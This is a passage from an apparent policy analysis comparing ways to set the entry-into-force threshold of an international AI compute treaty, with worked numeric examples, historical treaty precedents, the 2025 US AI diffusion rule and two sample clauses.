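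The ban also has to cover revisions made after the crossing. Otherwise the non-ratifiers that hid 6 units in the opening example could reveal them during the waiting period and claim that the ratifiers had never reached 55%. The 1996 HNS text allowed later data to end the treaty, but it left room for ordinary corrections by setting the level for ending the treaty 10 million tonnes below the level for starting it. The treaty would have lapsed if contributing cargo fell below 30 million tonnes in a year, although between 25 and 30 million the fund's assembly could keep it in force in exceptional circumstances. A compute treaty that allowed revisions after the crossing could use a similar gap, such as 55% to start and 45% to continue.

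## Rules that combine fixed and current shares

A rule that updates shares every quarter already combines the fixed and current approaches, because they stay fixed between updates. Drafters can also update the shares less often, mix old and new figures, or apply two tests at once.

The table below applies several such rules, with a 55% threshold, to the four-state example, in which A and B double their compute every year, C triples it and D quadruples it. In the first case, A deposits at signature and B after 18 months, when the two hold 51.8% of current compute. In the second, C deposits at signature and D after three years, when they hold 67.8%. If the aim is for ratifiers to hold at least 55% on the day of the test, only the second case should bring the treaty into force.

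| Rule | A, then B after 18 months | C, then D after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 70%, starts | 30%, does not start |
| Current shares | 51.8%, does not start | 67.8%, starts |
| New shares every two years | 70%, starts | 54.8%, does not start |
| New shares every three years | 70%, starts | 67.8%, starts |
| Each share fixed at deposit | 64.8%, starts | 56.8%, starts |
| Fixed and current shares must both pass | Does not start | Does not start |
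| Either fixed or current shares must pass | Starts | Starts |
| Average share in the latest yearly counts, up to three | 64.2%, starts | 54.8%, does not start |

### New shares at set intervals

If the depositary recalculates shares every two years, C and D miss the threshold by 0.2 percentage points at the second anniversary. Their combined share then stays the same until the fourth anniversary, when it is updated to 78.9%. Recalculating every three years happens to start the treaty a year earlier, because the shares are updated at the third anniversary, when C and D already meet the threshold.

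Shorter intervals still generally give smaller errors. If one group's yearly growth factor is 1.35 times the other's, as in the earlier example, coverage near 50% moves by about 15 points in two years and by less than 2 points in a quarter.

The main benefit of a long interval between updates is that governments can plan. B has 24 months to deposit under the two-year rule, compared with about 15 under current shares. But the official coverage of A and B drops from 70% to 45.2% at the update, so the treaty can lose about 25 points of coverage if a parliament votes a week late. In the last weeks before the update, A and B can also bring the treaty into force with less than half of the world's compute. C and D have the opposite interest and may wait for the new figures.

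A snapshot with an expiry date works in the same way, but drafters would decide how long it lasts based on how long they expect ratification to take. The Paris Agreement met its conditions in under a year, so a three-year snapshot would never have expired. Under Kyoto, a three-year snapshot would have needed replacing in December 2000 and December 2003, and Russia's deposit would have been counted using a table less than a year old.

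The replacement has to be automatic. If the signatories must agree on a new table, a state that did well under the old one can refuse, leaving the treaty without valid shares. The drafters should also specify that ratifications already deposited still count, at the new shares. Otherwise an early ratifier could argue that its consent had depended on the old shares.

### Each state's share fixed on the day it deposits

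Under this rule a government knows what its deposit adds, and nobody can reduce that contribution later. But shares from different dates are fractions of different totals, so their sum is not a share of any one total. If A and B deposit at signature, C after two years and D after three, their shares are 50%, 20%, 29.0% and 36.8%, which add up to 135.8%.

The total can also be far too low, so that the treaty is still not in force after every state has ratified. If C and D deposit at signature, they add 30%. If A and B follow four years later, when their shares have fallen to 15.1% and 6.0%, the total is 51.1%.

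The order of deposits also affects the total. In the table, C deposits first and D three years later, for a total of 56.8%. If D deposits first and C three years later, the total is only 41.0%, although the same two states hold the same chips. D can raise its contribution from 10% to 36.8% by waiting, so the fastest-growing state has the strongest reason to delay. A has a reason to deposit at once, but its 50% then stays in the total long after its actual share has fallen. If B deposits three years after A, at 9.2%, official coverage is 59.2%, although the two states then hold only 32.2%.

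Recalculating every ratifier's share each time a new instrument is deposited would solve all these problems, but that is a current-share rule tested only on days of deposit.

### Two tests at once

If ratifiers must pass the test under both fixed and current shares, A and B cannot start the treaty once their combined current share has dropped below 55%. The rule therefore prevents false starts on the day of the test. It does not prevent false blocks, because C and D would still fail under fixed shares. A country with a veto under either set of shares also has one under the combined rule. A has a veto under fixed shares, and D gains one under current shares late in the fourth year, so from then on the treaty cannot start without both countries.

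If passing either test is enough, no state can block the treaty alone once A loses its veto under current shares. But after three years, A and B could bring the treaty into force with their old shares, and C and D could do so with their new ones. Since either pair could act without the other, the rule offers little protection to the first ratifiers. That may be acceptable if the treaty only requires reporting, because a state loses little by reporting when others do not.

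A milder version of the double test sets different thresholds for the two measures, such as 55% of fixed shares and 50% of current shares. A and B would pass until nearly 20 months after signature, almost five months longer than with current shares alone, while C and D would still fail. The states outside the treaty could never hold more than half of the compute on the day the test was met.

### Averages and confirmation periods

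The treaty must specify how to calculate the average. After three years, C and D's combined share averages 54.8% over the last three yearly counts, just short of the threshold. If the depositary instead divides their total compute across the three counts by everyone's total, they have 1,620 of 2,600 units, or 62.3%, and pass easily. The second method gives two-thirds of the weight to the latest year because total compute has grown so much.

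Averaging reduces random errors as well as the effect of temporary build-ups. Averaging four counts with independent errors halves the typical error, but it doesn't reduce an error that all four share, such as a wrong assumption about how many chips a company exported. An average is also always somewhat out of date. Four quarterly counts, the newest taken on the day of the test, are four and a half months old on average. With the same growth gap, that would make coverage near 50% wrong by almost 3 points.

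A confirmation period guards against coverage that falls soon after the ratifiers cross the threshold. Suppose they must hold 55% when they cross it and again six months later. If A and B deposit after one year, they have 58.3% at the first test but only 51.8% at the second, so the treaty does not enter into force. C and D, which are growing faster than the others, would pass both tests.

This effectively raises the threshold for ratifiers that grow slowly. With the same growth gap, they need 58.7% at the crossing to keep 55% for six months, and 62.3% to keep it for a year. The rule also gives outsiders six more months to build, attract or disclose chips, and companies must wait for the second test to learn whether the treaty will bind them. A lower threshold for the second test, such as 50%, would let A and B pass and leave room for small errors. Testing only at the end is probably safer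 than requiring 55% throughout, because one bad estimate could otherwise undo a crossing.

### Fixed amounts

A treaty can avoid shares by requiring the ratifiers to hold a set amount of the resource. As with cargo under the HNS Convention, states outside the treaty then need not report their holdings, and they cannot lower the ratifiers' total by building more compute.

Two agreements on fishing-vessel safety have required both a minimum number of states and a minimum number of vessels to enter into force. A 1993 protocol required 15 states with 14,000 vessels at least 24 metres long, and it never entered into force. Its successor, the Cape Town Agreement of 2012, requires 22 states but only 3,600 vessels, and it counts those that operate on the high seas, according to ABS's *Regulatory News* (2026). Argentina's accession on 24 February 2026 brought the totals to 28 states and 3,754 vessels,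 according to IMO's *Cape Town Agreement* (2026), and the agreement will enter into force in February 2027.

IMO estimates that there are more than 45,000 fishing vessels of that length. The two counts are not strictly comparable, but the 28 states seem to have less than a tenth of these vessels, and China, which has the largest distant-water fleet, is not among the 28. Negotiators needed a new agreement to replace a number that had proved too high, and the new number is a poor guide to how much of the world's fleet the treaty will cover.

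The nuclear liability convention of 1997, which provides extra compensation after a reactor accident, fared better. It required ratification by five states that together had 400,000 units of installed nuclear capacity, where a unit is one megawatt of a reactor's thermal power. Japan's ratification on 15 January 2015 met the condition (IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Enters into Force* (2015)). JAIF, a Japanese nuclear industry association, puts the five earlier ratifiers at about 300,000 megawatts and Japan at about 140,000.

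Japan's reactors counted even though all of them were shut down at the time, following the Fukushima accident. The *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, as reproduced in the International Environmental Agreements Database, defines thermal power as the maximum that national authorities have authorised, regardless of what the reactor is producing. A compute clause would similarly need to specify whether chips that are installed but switched off count.

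The amount itself remained appropriate because the world's nuclear capacity grew by less than a tenth between 1997 and 2015. States are still joining the convention, which entered into force for Britain on 1 January 2026, according to the UK government's *Notice of commencement* (2026).

A condition set as a fixed amount of compute would soon become far too easy to meet. In the four-state example, 55 units is 55% of the total at signature, but within 18 months each of the four states holds more than that. After two years, B would meet the condition by itself with 12.9% of the world's compute.

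### A scheduled increase

Drafters could write a threshold that rises every year. Europe 2031 estimates that the world had about 30 gigawatts (GW) of AI compute at the start of 2026 and forecasts about 370 GW by 2031. A fixed threshold of 16.5 GW would be 55% of the 2026 total but 4.5% of the 2031 forecast. The schedule below keeps the threshold at 55% of the forecast, assuming that yearly growth slows steadily from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold.

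| Years after the start of 2026 | World compute (GW) | Threshold (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 66 | 36 |
| 2 | 125 | 69 |
| 3 | 207 | 114 |
| 4 | 296 | 163 |
| 5 | 370 | 203 |

The schedule works only if the forecast is accurate. If compute grows 2.6-fold in each of the first two years, the world total reaches 203 GW, and the 69 GW threshold is only 34% of it. If compute grows 1.5-fold a year, the total reaches 67.5 GW, and the treaty could not enter into force even if every state ratified. A drafter who assumed today's 2.2-fold annual growth for all five years would end with a threshold of 850 GW, more than twice the forecast world total.

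Linking the increase to measured world compute would correct these errors, but the treaty would then use a share again and need data from outsiders.

The United States has written a rising schedule for compute into its export control law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI diffusion rule (BIS 2025), which limited exports of advanced chips to most countries. In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House said that the country must not "offshore this critical technology".

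The rule measured chips by "total processing performance" (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it processes. According to the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed (2025), a middle-tier country such as India or Poland could receive 790 million TPP in total under ordinary licences. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that this is roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. A company based in one of these countries could also apply to be a trusted operator and receive a separate allocation in each country where it was approved. Each allocation began at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose every quarter to just over 5 billion by 2027, or about 320,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*).

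The company allocation therefore grew about eightfold, or between 2.1-fold and 2.8-fold a year, depending on when in 2027 it reached its final level. This is close to the recent growth of world compute. The country limit did not rise, so after two years in which world compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the limit's share of the world's stock would have fallen to 15% of its original size. Growth in compute makes a constant limit stricter but makes a constant amount in a treaty trigger easier to meet.

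BIS set allocations for only three years, explaining in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it would not set later ones because security needs and the AI industry were changing. A regulator can add years when it likes, but signatories to a treaty not yet in force usually cannot, so their schedule needs a final line specifying what happens after the last year listed.

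The rule also limited where large American companies could put their compute. They had to keep at least half of it in the United States and could place no more than a quarter outside the closest allies, and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. These limits needed no schedule because they rose with a company's total. A company with a million chips could place 70,000 in one such country, and 182,000 if its total grew to 2.6 million. Each company could calculate its limits because it knew its own total. A treaty trigger needs a world total, which no single holder knows. A company could still have exceeded 7% by retiring old chips at home, without sending any more abroad.

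Nobody can say how well this would have worked, because on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025)). It promised to publish a formal repeal and a replacement later (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025)). A copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked on 26 August 2026, still includes instructions for applicants on calculating TPP for countries with an allocation.

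### Starting without the threshold

Commodity trade agreements often let the states that have ratified bring the agreement into force even if the threshold isn't met. The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006, in the text published by the UK government, sets out three stages for entry into force.

The agreement could enter into force definitively from 1 February 2008 if 12 producing countries with 60% of the producers' votes, as listed in an annex, and 10 consuming countries with 60% of tropical timber imports in 2005 had joined. If they had not, 10 producers with 50% of the votes and seven consumers with 50% of the imports could start it provisionally within the next six months. Governments that had only promised to apply the agreement provisionally also counted towards this lower threshold. If that threshold was not met by 1 September 2008, the UN Secretary-General had to invite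 the governments that had joined or made this promise to a meeting, where they could decide to put the agreement into force "among themselves in whole or in part".

The agreement entered into force under the first stage on 7 December 2011, according to the United Nations' *International Tropical Timber Agreement, 2006*. By then, the fallback had been available for more than three years. Governments had little need to hurry because they had extended the previous timber agreement. A first treaty on compute would have no predecessor to extend, so its ratifiers might use a fallback sooner.

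Such a clause would help C and D, which cannot start the treaty under fixed shares if A stays out. At a meeting after three years, they could agree to bring it into force between themselves without A. Early ratifiers would keep the protection of the 55% threshold as long as the treaty bound only the states that agreed at the meeting. If a majority could bind the rest, a state that had ratified because of the threshold could be bound without the threshold being met.

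The words "in part" may be the most useful for a compute treaty. Ratifiers could start with the registers and inspections and delay limits on training runs until more states had joined. The registers would also supply better figures for later tests, at least for the states that had joined.

A fallback cannot prevent members from leaving. The United States gave notice on 23 July 2026 that it was leaving the timber agreement, effective 21 October, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. The thresholds in Article 39 apply only to entry into force, so the agreement continues without the United States.

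### Two sample clauses

The first clause uses a snapshot that expires, with a fallback:

> 1. This Agreement enters into force sixty days after the first date on which at least five States have deposited their instruments and together hold at least 55 per cent of the total compute in the table that applies on that date.
> 2. The table in Annex A applies for twenty-four months from adoption. The Secretariat then issues a new table every twenty-four months, using the method in Annex B and each State's compute three months before the date of issue. Earlier deposits count at the shares in the new table.
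> 3. No revision of a table takes effect while that table applies. A later table does not affect a threshold that States have already met.
> 4. If this Agreement is not in force thirty-six months after adoption, the Depositary shall convene the States that have deposited their instruments. Those that agree may bring all or part of this Agreement into force among themselves.

Under this clause, A and B have two years to start the treaty. C and D count as 51.5% in the second table because its figures are three months old, but they can use the fallback a year later.

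The second clause uses current shares:

> 1. This Agreement enters into force sixty days after the first date on which at least five States have deposited their instruments and those States together hold at least 55 per cent of the total compute in the latest quarterly table.
> 2. Within thirty days after each quarter, the Secretariat shall publish every State's compute on the last day of that quarter. It shall use verified reports where it has them and the estimates described in Annex B where it does not.
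> 3. The Depositary shall test the condition whenever a State deposits and whenever the Secretariat publishes a table.
> 4. Once States have met the condition, no later change or correction affects entry into force.

Because each table remains in use until the next one appears, A and B can bring the treaty into force until about month 19, and C and D reach the threshold in about month 28. The required head count of five would have to be lowered in this four-state example. Both clauses need an annex that defines which chips count and whether they are assigned to the country of their location, owner or user. Both also need a secretariat that can work before the treaty is in force, so the signatories would have to fund one separately or provisionally apply the part of the treaty that creates it.

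The first clause is better if no likely group of ratifiers is close to the threshold. The United States had 72% of delivered compute in mid-2026. If its share fell by 8 points a year, the fastest it has recently risen, it would still hold 56% after two years, so a two-year table would be reliable at a threshold of 55% but might not be at 70%. The clause also suits governments that will accept one careful count but no continuing measurement before the treaty binds them. It is also better if the treaty limits how many chips each state may have, because a ratifier that starts limiting its chips early does not lower coverage while the table applies.

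The second clause is better if ratification may take many years, likely coverage is close to the threshold, and the secretariat can measure the large holders well, including those that don't join. If the data are as uncertain as Epoch AI's sales figures, quarterly tables would mostly show changes in the estimates rather than in actual holdings. Drafters who choose this clause would need verified counts of the largest sites before the first states deposit their ratifications.
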